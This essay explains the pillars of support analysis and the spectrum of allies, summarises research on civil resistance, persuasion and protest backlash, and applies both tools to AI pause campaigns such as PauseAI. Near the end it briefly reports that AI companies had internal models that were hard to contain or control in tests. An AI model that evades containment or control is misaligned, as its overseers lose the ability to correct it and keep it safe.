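# Pillars of support and the spectrum of allies in AI safety advocacy

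## What is a pillars of support analysis, and what theory of power lies behind it?

A pillars of support analysis and the spectrum of allies are two planning exercises that activists use to decide whom to influence. In a pillars analysis, they list the institutions whose cooperation keeps an opponent in power, such as the police, the civil service and business, and look for ways to weaken that cooperation. In the spectrum of allies, they sort social groups into five positions, from active allies to active opponents. Campaigns for a pause in AI development are a new setting for both exercises. Groups such as PauseAI want an international treaty to halt the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). They face companies and elected governments, whereas the inventors of the pillars analysis had dictators in mind.

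### Two pictures of power

The theory behind the pillars comes from Gene Sharp (1928–2018), an American scholar of nonviolent action, who set it out in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp contrasted two views of political power. In the monolithic view, power belongs to whoever is at the top of a fixed structure that outlasts individual rulers, and ordinary people depend on the ruler's goodwill. In the pluralistic view, also called the consent theory of power, rulers depend on the people. Their power comes from many parts of society, and they keep it only while enough people obey and cooperate.

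In Sharp's sense, people "consent" to a government whether they support it gladly, obey it out of fear, or obey without ever having thought about it. A clerk who detests the government but still stamps its forms is consenting, because the government's work still gets done.

Sharp named six sources from which a ruler's power comes. Robert Helvey (2004), in *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*, a handbook that draws heavily on Sharp, describes them roughly as follows:

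- authority, the accepted right to give orders, which is why autocrats go to the trouble of rigging elections;
- human resources, the number of people who obey and assist the ruler;
- skills and knowledge, since no president can personally collect taxes, run an airport and investigate crimes;
- intangible factors, such as religion and a society's attitudes to obedience;
- material resources, including money, property, transport and communications;
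- sanctions, the means of punishing disobedience, from prison down to the loss of a pension.

Sharp argues that even sanctions depend on consent, because a ruler cannot use soldiers to punish people unless the soldiers obey. Somebody must make the arrest, guard the prisoner and process the paperwork, and each of those people could refuse. The theory therefore depends on why people obey, which Sharp said they do for several reasons at once. Helvey lists habit, fear of punishment, self-interest, a sense of moral obligation, belief that the ruler is more than human, personal identification with the ruler, indifference, and a lack of confidence in one's own judgement. A campaign has to know which of these is at work, because each requires a different response. A frightened official needs protection or company, while one who obeys to keep a salary needs a reason to think it will still be paid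 after a change of government.

Some rulers depend less on their populations than the theory's more sweeping statements suggest. Helvey gives the example of a government that has nationalised its oil industry, which relies less on taxes and so has less to fear from taxpayers. The theory still applies, but the government now depends mainly on the cooperation of oil workers, engineers and foreign buyers.

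The central idea is much older than Sharp. Helvey traces it to Étienne de la Boétie, who wrote in sixteenth-century France that tyrants wither when people give them nothing, and to Tolstoy, who asked in 1908 how thirty thousand Englishmen could have subdued two hundred million Indians unless the Indians had helped. Gandhi built a campaign on the same idea. The political theorist Carl Friedrich, reviewing Sharp's volumes, complained that Sharp thought the view was much more original than it was. Sharp did develop it more fully and systematically, and his work includes a catalogue of 198 methods of nonviolent action. Many of these are forms of noncooperation, which means deliberately withholding work, obedience, business or other help.

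### What Sharp wrote and what Helvey added

Activist guides often credit the pillars to Sharp. The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, credits Sharp with the idea that power rests on consent and Helvey with the observation that consent mostly reaches a ruler through institutions. That is about right, though the record is less clear-cut.

Helvey, a career US Army infantry officer, met Sharp at Harvard in 1987–88. He wrote that the first four chapters of his book, including the second, on pillars of support, derive from Sharp's work. The book's glossary, prepared by Sharp's own organisation, the Albert Einstein Institution, defines pillars of support as the institutions and sections of society that supply a regime with its sources of power. Sharp's later book *Waging Nonviolent Struggle* has nearly the same definition and includes an appendix by Helvey on planning.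 It is unclear who coined the term, which may predate Helvey's book. He reprints a working paper from the Burmese opposition, dated 1992, with "Pillars of Support" as one of its headings, but the printed version also includes a population estimate for 1995, so someone revised it and the heading could be a later addition.

Helvey's own contribution was to turn a theory about the sources of power into a planning procedure, adapting the format that military planners use to assess an enemy. The pillars made this possible because they are institutions that planners can list and contact. A customs service, for example, has offices, a chain of command, a payroll and employees with opinions, whereas a source of power such as "skills and knowledge" is too abstract to approach directly.

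### Carrying out an analysis

The analysis starts by identifying an opponent and the decision the campaign wants. The Burmese paper opens by naming the military council then in power, and states that the opposition aims to remove it, install an elected federal government and prevent a later coup. Helvey warns against aims such as "a better life for all", which are too vague to plan around. He also advises against issuing demands that a movement cannot yet enforce, because failing to carry out a threat damages its credibility.

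Next the planners list the pillars. Helvey discusses the police, the military, civil servants, the media, business, young people, workers, religious organisations and non-governmental organisations, but the list has to fit the case. For Burma it included military intelligence, foreign investors and neighbouring governments. The planners also list their own movement's pillars, because its opponent will be trying to weaken them.

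For each institution, they then ask what it supplies and what keeps its members loyal. Two of Helvey's examples show why the answers matter. Police officers usually live among the people they police, so they have neighbours and relatives who can contradict what the government tells them about protesters. Soldiers often live apart, with their own housing, shops and schools, which is one reason governments facing an uprising bring in army units from elsewhere, as Burma did in 1988 and China in 1989. Civil servants depend on obedience for their livelihoods, so few of them can oppose a government openly until other pillars have visibly weakened. A plan that relied on the civil service to act first would probably fail, even if most of its members sympathised.

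The planners also divide each pillar by loyalty, because an institution need not change sides as a whole. The last diagram in Helvey's book is titled "Loyalty Pie", and the Burmese paper lists similar divisions as "political fissures": army commanders against military intelligence, moderates against hard-liners, junior officers against senior ones, privates against sergeants. An article in Just Security on the pillars of the Trump administration likewise argues that small shifts of loyalty inside a pillar can have large effects, and that even slight doubt about whether the government can keep paying public salaries may be enough to set off a decisive shift.

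Finally, the movement has to choose between pulling and pushing. Pulling means drawing members of an institution towards the movement, for instance by assuring them that they will keep their jobs, while pushing means attacking the institution in a way that drives its members closer to the ruler. Helvey firmly prefers pulling. He describes a riot commander who finds a son or daughter in the front rank of a demonstration. The commander hesitates, the government replaces the commander with someone less experienced, and the movement now has a resentful ex-commander to recruit. For the same reason, Helvey is wary of shunning officials and their families. He considers shunning a legitimate form of noncooperation, but if done clumsily it can undo months of quiet persuasion.

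A movement can try to pull the police to its side without forgiving every officer. Helvey suggests keeping dossiers on individuals who have tortured or killed, storing copies abroad, and letting the government find out about them. The rest of the police can then see that the movement has no quarrel with them.

### The Serbian police in 2000

The standard example is Serbia, where the movement Otpor ("Resistance!") campaigned against Slobodan Milošević. One of its founders, Slobodan Djinovic, later co-wrote a training curriculum that has introduced activists in many countries to the pillars. Helvey's account of how the wider opposition prepared for the 2000 election fits the steps of the analysis well.

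The opposition wanted Milošević to accept defeat at the polls. It expected fraud, so it ran its own count, from the ballot boxes to Belgrade, and announced the result before the official tally. This was aimed at his authority. To stay in office after losing, he needed the police and the army to impose sanctions.

According to Helvey, the officers stayed in place largely because they worried about their own future. For several months the opposition worked to convince members of the police, the military and the government that a democratic Serbia would still need them and would not purge their leaders. According to an account quoted by the Commons Library, activists also gave soldiers presents and had friendly chats with them, until the soldiers could see that they and the protesters lived under the same repressive regime. The opposition was pulling people away from the regime in this way long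 before it needed an officer to refuse an order.

When Milošević declared that a runoff was necessary, hundreds of thousands of people marched on parliament in Belgrade. The police refused to hold the roadblocks meant to keep the marchers out of the city. The army declined to intervene, saying the election was a political matter. Two people died that day, one of a heart attack and one in a traffic accident.

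It is harder to say how much the persuasion explains the refusals. Helvey adds that the movement was clearly winning by then, and that military men had an interest in positioning themselves for whatever came next. Officers who had been won over in the spring would have behaved the same way at the roadblocks as officers who switched sides in October. Helvey's comparison with Zimbabwe helps a little. The opposition there went into the March 2002 election with a get-out-the-vote drive and an appeal for international pressure, but no detailed plan for a stolen result. Robert Mugabe declared victory, and two calls for a general strike later that year failed. But Mugabe had also raised youth militias with promises of food and pay, so the two cases differ in the opponent as well as in the planning.

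### Evidence from other campaigns

Single cases will not settle this. The best-known study of many cases is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

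Sharp and Helvey would have given part of the same explanation. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more backgrounds, so more participants have relatives or friends in the police or government ministries, and defections in the security forces raise the odds of success. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, summarises what a campaign needs as sustained, diverse participation and the ability to shift the loyalty of a regime's supporters and vary tactics without turning to violence under repression.

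The comparison has limits because these movements were not randomly assigned to violence or nonviolence. A group may well take up arms because peaceful protest cannot move its government. Defections are also hard to interpret. As the Serbian case shows, they can cause a regime to fall, but people may also defect because everyone can see it is falling.

Nonviolent campaigns have since succeeded less often. In a 2020 essay, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 had succeeded, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did worse, at around 8 per cent. Governments have learned how to respond, but Chenoweth also pointed to the movements themselves, which had become smaller on average and relied heavily on street demonstrations. Consent theory may explain why that would matter, since a march does not directly deprive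 a ruler of anything, as a strike by port workers does. Helvey had already classed protests as indirect attacks, useful mainly for exposing a government's conduct and changing minds.

None of these figures shows whether deliberately targeting pillars works. A campaign might win defections by following a plan, or merely by growing so large that officials lose their nerve. Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks (2022), in *A Dynamic Model of Nonviolent Resistance Strategy*, compared strategies by simulating campaigns on a computer. Campaigns that directly targeted the pillars produced more defections than the others did, even when they were small. Small and medium-sized movements were more likely to succeed by concentrating on the least loyal pillars than by relying on rapid mobilisation and numbers alone. This is the most direct evidence for the tool, but it comes from a simulation whose designers assumed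 that the regime depends on pillars. The advantage of targeting the least loyal pillar also depends on knowing which one it is, and real campaigners often have to guess.

*Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) examines what resistance campaigns and four kinds of pillar did in a random sample of periods when democracies were eroding. Civil resistance was associated with the protection of democracy, but it succeeded less often than it does against outright autocracies. Quiet diplomacy and relationship-building were most strongly associated with shifts in pillars' loyalty, which fits Helvey's advice to pull. Noncooperation by institutions that had already shifted was particularly successful. These findings are again associations, and activists may find it easiest to build relationships with institutions that are already wavering.

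### Two criticisms of the theory

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist sympathetic to nonviolent action, published the classic critique, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, in 1989. Martin objected that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, which fits dictatorships but fits most other forms of power poorly. Capitalism, patriarchy and bureaucracy have no ruler from whom everyone could withdraw consent. A middle manager both takes and gives orders, and a man may be powerless at work but dominant at home. People in such structures often cannot withdraw individually without ruining themselves, and calling their position consent hides what keeps them there.

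Martin also supplied much of the reply. Structural theories explain more, but they tend to leave activists with nothing to do, while Sharp's theory is valuable because it points to actions that ordinary people can take. Mark and Paul Engler, two American writers on social movements whom the Commons Library quotes, add that people do not deal with a regime merely as individuals, because their social and professional roles shape their decisions about when to cooperate. A list of pillars therefore restores some of the structure missing from Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects.

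Helvey observes that international firms may not care whether a government is democratic or tyrannical, because they care about profit, and his remedy is to convince them that change is coming. That could work on a firm deciding which side to back, but it would do little where the firm's profit depends on the practice the campaign wants to stop. An analyst can consider this dependence when asking why each pillar stays loyal, but the procedure doesn't require it.

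The other criticism is about the theory's origins. *Change Agent*, a two-part essay in the online journal nonsite, presents Sharp as a Cold War defence intellectual. The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling recruited him to Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where he held a post for thirty years alongside colleagues such as Henry Kissinger. He developed his core theory there with Defense Department money. The Albert Einstein Institution, with Helvey as a consultant, took regular funding from bodies that channel US government money, and it trained movements in state socialist countries whose governments were resisting privatisation and austerity. The essay connects this history to the theory itself. Sharp saw the centralised state as the main source of violence in the modern world and wanted to hand its functions to independent institutions, which the essay likens to privatisation.

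Helvey's own book confirms some of these links. It acknowledges a grant from the United States Institute of Peace and describes how he met Sharp while at Harvard as an Army fellow. The defence has to be that a theory's sponsors do not determine whether it is true. La Boétie and Gandhi, who had no Pentagon backing, also thought that rulers depend on cooperation. The theory has also served more than one side. *Change Agent* reports that Noam Chomsky and Howard Zinn praised Sharp, and that nearly every major American protest movement of the past forty years has used his ideas. It concludes that movements may be able to use them against corporate power in the United States, provided they understand Sharp and the limits of what he wrote.

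The tool's history helps explain what it leaves out. Helvey wrote for people trying to bring down a government, and his worked examples are mostly foreign autocracies. He says much more about how to make a state unable to function than about how to get a working state to regulate someone else.

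## How does the spectrum of allies exercise work, and what evidence supports it?

The spectrum of allies comes from the American civil rights movement, which wanted to change the law in a country with an elected government. The activists Martin Oppenheimer and George Lakey wrote *A Manual for Direct Action* in 1964, because civil rights leaders wanted a manual but were too busy to write one, and it was published as a book in 1965. Lakey recalled in the online magazine Waging Nonviolence (2017) that some organisers in the South jokingly called it their first aid handbook, for use until Dr King arrived.

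In an earlier Waging Nonviolence article, Lakey explains that he and Oppenheimer also wanted a tool to help a whole group come up with good ideas for its next action. They saw the government as potentially friendlier than the Ku Klux Klan and did not assume it was the main enemy.

Lakey's organisation, Training for Change, later described the exercise for facilitators in *Spectrum of Allies*, a one-page sheet that credits the manual. The pacifist network War Resisters' International adapted the sheet for its handbook. This version, *Spectrum of allies* (Clark, Gárate and colleagues, 2014), allows at least thirty minutes for the exercise. Lakey describes a half-circle with many slices and no fixed labels, but the five standard positions appear in another *Spectrum of allies*, by Beautiful Trouble, a network of trainers in creative protest.

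### Running the exercise

The facilitator starts with one specific issue or demand, because the same group can be an opponent on one issue and an ally on another. Lakey's example is a religious group that strongly opposes the activists on reproductive rights but may take a different view of immigrant rights. The facilitator then draws a horizontal line with the campaign at the left end and its opponents at the right, adds a half-circle above it, and divides this into five wedges:

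- active allies, who agree with the campaign and are working alongside it;
- passive allies, who agree but do nothing about it;
- neutrals, who are uninvolved or uninformed;
- passive opponents, who disagree but do not try to stop the campaign;
- active opponents, who organise against it.

Participants next place groups in the wedges, and the groups need to be specific. "Mothers" is too broad, according to Beautiful Trouble, since wealthy mothers in gated communities may belong in one wedge and mothers who sell goods at a market in another. The trainer Nadine Bloch warns that with broad labels, participants cannot work out what to say to anyone or what it would take to reach them. In a newer version, Training for Change's *Spectrum of Support*, participants have to justify each placement by what the group has said or done. Lakey suggests leaving disagreements to a smaller committee that can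 do some research.

The group then decides whom to try to move. Clark and colleagues suggest asking which groups the campaign has access to or credibility with, which ones nobody is reaching, and which ones the campaign is best suited to persuade. Training for Change also asks which groups have the most effect on the opponent.

Finally, participants design an action for each group they have chosen. A passive ally may need only an invitation and a low-risk first task, while a neutral group needs information and someone it knows. The campaign has to address passive opponents' fears without provoking them into active opposition. In a follow-up exercise, Training for Change's *Moving Your Allies*, small teams have five minutes to find an argument, a tactic and one simple request, then try them on a facilitator playing the group. In its example, a local food campaign treats a supermarket chain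 as a passive opponent. The team argues that fresher food sells better and asks for one special display.

### Why active opponents can stay where they are

Training for Change tells facilitators to share the "good news" that a campaign usually doesn't have to convert its opponents, even when they hold power. It is enough for much of society to move one step toward the campaign. As in the consent theory behind the pillars, active opponents need other people's votes, money or silence, and a campaign can reduce that support without changing the opponents' minds. Lakey says he does not start campaigns to win over his most extreme opponents, and adds that Gandhi never seems to have reconciled Churchill to the loss of India.

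If an active opponent can decide the question alone, as a building's owner can when tenants ask for repairs, moving other groups toward support helps only if it puts pressure on that opponent.

Lakey thinks campaigns often stall because activists become obsessed with their opponents and forget the people in between. His example is the protests at the 2000 Republican convention in Philadelphia. A recent case of police brutality had given the activists the moral advantage, but after thousands more arrived, they stopped thinking strategically. By the end, he writes, nearly every group in the city had a higher opinion of the police than of the protesters.

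Lakey also describes a workshop in Jakarta for students who had helped bring down the Suharto dictatorship in 1998. Some wanted to use violence in their next campaign. He asked them to draw a spectrum and consider how each group would react, and team after team concluded that they could win only without violence. The exercise evidently changed the students' plans, but we can't tell from his account whether the new plans worked.

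### Freedom Summer

Trainers usually illustrate the exercise with Freedom Summer. In 1964 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a leading civil rights organisation in the South, brought white students from the North to help register Black voters in Mississippi. In Beautiful Trouble's account, many northern students already sympathised with the movement but had no way to join it. They were passive allies, so inviting them to take part mattered more than persuading them.

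The students saw the violence against Black people who tried to vote, and many wrote home about it. Their parents now had a personal connection to the struggle, so families that had been neutral became passive allies and often brought friends and workplaces with them. In the autumn the students went back to their universities and organised there. Segregationists in the South had not shifted towards the movement at all, and their violence helped persuade people elsewhere.

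Beautiful Trouble describes this chain of shifts as a deliberate strategy. SNCC may well have reasoned this way, but there is no sign it used the exercise. Lakey says the manual was ready "just in time" for the summer, and SNCC must have done much of its planning by then. Beautiful Trouble also gives no figures for how many families or workplaces changed position. The movement had been holding sit-ins and marches for years, so it is hard to say how much of the change in national opinion came from the students' letters.

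### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign maps 100 local organisations, and a quarter of the groups in each of the three middle wedges then move one step towards the campaign. Five passive allies become active, ten neutrals become passive allies, and seven passive opponents become neutral.

| Position | At the start | After the shift | If five passive opponents also turn active |
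|---|---|---|---|
| Active allies | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Passive allies | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Neutral | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| Passive opponents | 28 | 21 | 16 |
| Active opponents | 8 | 8 | 13 |

Allies rise from 24 to 34 and opponents fall from 36 to 29, so the campaign now has more allies than opponents, even though no active opponent has moved.

The last column adds a backlash. The totals for allies and opponents stay the same, but active opponents now outnumber active allies by 13 to 9, and they are the ones who will turn up at the council meeting. Training for Change's original sheet warns facilitators about this kind of polarisation, but says a campaign can still win if enough of society moves towards its side.

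The count also treats organisations as equal. If the ten neutrals that became allies are small clubs, and one of the new active opponents is the town's largest employer, the campaign may be worse off than when it started. In Freedom Summer, the students mattered partly because their families had votes and connections that Mississippi's disenfranchised Black residents mostly lacked.

### How far people move

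Field experiments on individual voters suggest that the example is optimistic in assuming a campaign can shift a quarter of the middle. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate Americans vote for in a general election. Contact many months before the election often changed minds, but the effect faded before polling day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters could not just follow their party. An advocacy campaign may therefore find people easier to persuade before the parties take sides on its issue.

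Longer conversations can do better. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments on what activists call deep canvassing, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The first, on unauthorised immigrants, randomly assigned people to one of three conversations. One group heard arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. A second group heard the same and also exchanged personal stories with a canvasser who listened without judging. A comparison group had a short chat about something else.

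The arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the conversations included stories, people strongly supported an average of 33 per cent of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 29 per cent in the comparison group, and the effect on overall attitudes lasted at least four months. The share of policies that people supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The conversations may therefore have strengthened existing support more than they won over opponents. Two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, also found small positive effects, and the effect was smaller in the one that used phone calls.

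The story may matter more than the listening. *Listen for a change?*, a later experiment with 1,485 people, varied the two separately in video calls of about ten minutes with canvassers. A story about an undocumented immigrant still had an effect five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make them easier to persuade.

Activists may also be unable to tell who is persuadable. Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know* describes how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find voters who responded to canvassing. In one state, using the results to choose whom to canvass produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing people by polling, experience and intuition. Workshop participants rely mostly on experience and intuition when they fill in the wedges, so their map is best treated as a set of guesses to test.

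All these experiments measured individuals, whereas the exercise mainly deals with groups. An organisation's board can vote to change its position even if few members have changed their minds, or keep it when most of them have. The experiments give some idea of how hard it is to persuade people, but they don't show how many of 100 organisations a campaign might move.

### When protest drives people away

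A tactic that attracts one wedge may repel another. In one version of this problem, which researchers call the activist's dilemma, moderate protests struggle to get attention while extreme ones get the wrong kind, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). But a radical group may also make moderates look more reasonable, which is known as the positive radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", found evidence of it in donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022).

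*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a more moderate group. Participants read about a group with either radical or moderate tactics, then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced average support for the first group from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates was 73 after radical tactics and 69 after moderate ones. The moderates gained much less support than the radicals lost. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the groups in sequence may exaggerate the contrast.

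Other researchers did not find this benefit. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, extreme actions did not help a more moderate group, and they lowered support for the group responsible, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

Studies of real protests tend to be less discouraging. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* reports that concern about the climate rose after protests in Germany, with no significant sign that confrontational ones backfired. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public around the time Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth,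 a moderate group.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group over three years. Only 16 per cent of the public viewed it favourably, yet 82 per cent considered climate change an important issue. Press coverage of oil and gas licences, the group's target, rose and fell with coverage of the group. But in a small survey, only 17 of 250 people could say roughly what it was demanding. Support for a ban on new licences fell in mid-2023, mainly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the government's messaging and conclude that the protests had no discernible effect on opinion in either direction. However, ministers cited the group to justify harsher protest laws.

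In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) suggest why the results differ. Most negative findings come from laboratory experiments with fictional groups, which measure first reactions, whereas people may get used to real groups over time. Their study used 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After a burst of coverage of the radical group Last Generation, comments about the moderate Fridays for Future became more favourable on left-leaning sites and less favourable on right-leaning ones. Neither pattern held over longer periods. Activists therefore have good reason to ask how each wedge will react to an action, but they should not be too confident of the answer.

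### Does training help?

There is much less evidence on whether learning to use tools like this one makes campaigns more successful. Chenoweth and Stephan examined revolutionary nonviolent uprisings since 2000 in *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns*, published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict. Campaigns whose activists had received training before mobilisation peaked were more likely to have high participation, few deaths and defections from the regime. Training may not have caused these outcomes, since better-organised movements may also be the ones that seek it out. The finding also may not apply to campaigns for a new law, which differ from revolutions.

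Bloch's *Education and Training in Nonviolent Resistance* (United States Institute of Peace) calls the strategic value of training "relatively understudied". Her report draws on four successful movements, so it cannot show how often well-trained movements fail. The Nonviolent Action Trainers Network's *Trainer Research Summary* (2025) uses 71 survey responses and 20 interviews to record what trainers think works. Many trainers complained that groups ask them for short sessions unconnected to any particular campaign.

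None of this research tests the spectrum of allies exercise separately from the rest of a training programme, so new movements that hold training events, such as PauseAI, have little evidence to help them decide how much time to give it.

### Using the two tools together

Beautiful Trouble recommends mapping the pillars first and then drawing the spectrum. The pillars show whose cooperation matters, which the invented count of 100 organisations left out. The spectrum helps campaigners move the people inside each pillar towards their side. In a campaign for free buses, for example, a pillars analysis might show that the scheme cannot run without the drivers' union. The campaigners could then draw a half-circle for the union alone, with a sympathetic branch secretary among the passive allies and drivers who fear overcrowding among the passive opponents. The result would look much like Helvey's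 loyalty pie, with a next step added for each group.

The two tools can also lead a campaign to different choices. The Ecologist's *Movement power* describes a training method that uses both and adds deliberate polarisation, in which activists choose actions that win over most neutrals even if some people move closer to the opposition. That may be worthwhile when each group counts equally, but it is a mistake if the people driven away work inside the pillar the campaign most needs, where Helvey would have spent months on quiet persuasion. For example, if a road blockade wins over students but turns the bus drivers against the scheme, the spectrum may show a net gain even though the campaign has lost the one group it cannot succeed without.

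## How have AI safety campaigners used the two tools?

No AI safety campaign appears to have published a pillars of support analysis or a spectrum of allies. PauseAI would be the most likely to, because it trains volunteers in many countries and draws on research into social movements, but neither tool appears in its main planning documents. Much of PauseAI's reasoning still resembles the two tools. Campaigners have also publicly named enough institutions and groups to sketch a version of each for frontier AI.

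### What volunteers learn

In its guide to local organising, PauseAI advises new groups to pick a goal, such as persuading their members of Congress to support a treaty, and work backwards to tactics. Its sample plan includes 10 articles and letters in local newspapers and 50 phone calls to congressional offices. PauseAI also advises organisers to know how each tactic leads to the goal, so a group that builds alliances with community organisations should be able to explain why those alliances would sway an official. This is close to the thinking behind both tools, but the guide has no step for listing whose cooperation the AI companies need or for sorting local groups by their attitude to a pause.

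For further training, the guide refers volunteers to "over 70 organizations", probably those listed in Activist Handbook's *Trainings for activists*. That list includes Training for Change, Beautiful Trouble, the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, and CANVAS, the training centre that Srdja Popovic of Otpor founded. Training for Change, like Beautiful Trouble, connects the spectrum to the pillars. A local group could easily have learned the tools this way, though none seems to have reported doing so.

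PauseAI's own training event, PauseCon, started in London in June 2025 with sessions on community building, social media and digital organising. Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* puts attendance at around 60 volunteers. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseCon London 2025*, shows 96, perhaps because some people signed up but did not come.

PauseAI offered workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organising in Brussels in February 2026. About 80 people from 15 countries took part, according to PauseAI's mid-2026 strategy post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. They write that within weeks, participants had founded a Belgian chapter and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk.

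PauseAI US, a separate organisation, planned its own conference for Washington in April 2026. The announcement, *PauseCon US*, listed workshops on lobbying and grassroots support, as well as meetings at congressional offices. PauseAI returned to London in September. Its event page, *PauseCon London 2026*, shows 107 attendees and includes "coalition strategy and campaign planning" among the workshop topics. Trainers may well have taught the spectrum of allies in that session, but the published programmes give only broad topics, so this is unconfirmed.

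### PauseAI's theory of how a pause could happen

The strategy post opens with an imagined member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and her voters are not writing to her about it. Da Rui and Fournes think a constituency is missing, meaning an organised body of citizens whose concern politicians can see and count.

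PauseAI sees its job as building a public mandate, creating political will in several major governments, and being ready to act when a crisis suddenly makes change possible. It expects scientists and policy organisations to supply most of the rest, namely agreement among elites that pausing is responsible and a technical framework ready for use.

The theory comes from social movement writers other than Sharp and Helvey. One is Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist, who argued that a movement needs people in four roles. Citizens make the concern seem normal, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda, and change agents organise everyone else. PauseAI casts itself as a change agent and policy groups such as ControlAI as reformers. A campaign could use Moyer's roles to divide up work within the movement and the spectrum to map where outside groups stand.

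Da Rui and Fournes borrow the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians notice movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They therefore don't mind if volunteers write clumsy letters, because experts can make the argument and the letters show how many voters care enough to write.

They also cite the political scientist Hahrie Han, who found that groups build more lasting power by developing their members' abilities than by just turning them out for an event. PauseAI accordingly wants each organiser to train others. Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, which they also cite, helps explain how passive allies become active. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, rather than in the strength of their convictions.

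The post cites Mark and Paul Engler, whom the Commons Library quotes on the pillars, for a different idea, the "moment of the whirlwind". This is when an event sets off a surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual membership. PauseAI wants chapters and trained volunteers in place before one happens.

Like Sharp, PauseAI assumes that people in power depend on other people's support. But while Otpor tried to take away the support that kept Milošević in office, PauseAI mostly tries to give sympathetic politicians enough support to act. Its approach to opponents is closer to the spectrum of allies. It hopes to inform people who have never heard of the risk, and to show leaders who feel trapped in a race that cooperation is possible. It does not expect to persuade companies and governments that would knowingly risk everyone's lives, so it wants a treaty to bind them.

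One reader of the post objected that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, citing the "Fable ban", in which the US executive branch moved against an Anthropic model with no visible campaign behind it. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency, but replied that another administration can undo such a decision just as quickly, and that an international pause would need lasting commitment.

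### The pillars of frontier AI

PauseAI's main opponents are the few companies that build frontier AI, and it wants them to stop making their AI more capable. Campaigners' statements and actions suggest that six pillars support these companies: chip suppliers, staff, investors, customers, governments and the communities that host data centres.

Chip suppliers provide the hardware. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a supply chain in which Nvidia designs virtually all the chips for training AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three paused, the whole industry would too. This is overstated, since Google trains models on chips of its own design and the chips already in data centres would keep running, but TSMC and ASML are hard to replace. PauseAI proposes lobbying all three companies and the governments with leverage over them, but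 the achievements listed in its strategy post include no campaign aimed at any of them. There is no sign that the companies have become more open to a pause, and they earn a great deal of money from AI chips.

Staff supply the skills and knowledge, and their doubts have become much more public. Irreplaceable's web page for a US protest in October 2026, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. It also quotes researchers still at the two companies who think AI might kill everyone. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

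Most of these employees still consent, in Sharp's sense, because they still do the work. The resignation is a defection, and da Rui and Fournes regard such departures as an important signal. It is much less clear whether campaigners caused any of this. Axios also reported that both companies had internal models that were hard to contain or control in tests, which would alarm staff even if no one had protested.

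Campaigners disagree about how to approach AI company staff. In the discussion under PauseAI's strategy post, a PauseAI US employee defended telling people that it is morally wrong to join an AI company, even in sales or design. Helvey would probably have called this pushing. Critics there complained that personal attacks made it harder to work with the organisation, the kind of damage Helvey feared from clumsy shunning.

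Investors provide money, but campaigners have barely tried to influence them. A volunteer with PauseAI Australia suggested ethical investment guidelines that would count a company's contribution to catastrophic risk against it. When a colleague raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, someone with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could set up a sham scheme, and gave examples from greenwashing. The exchange was in effect a small pillars analysis, though it wasn't called one, and no campaign seems to have come of it yet.

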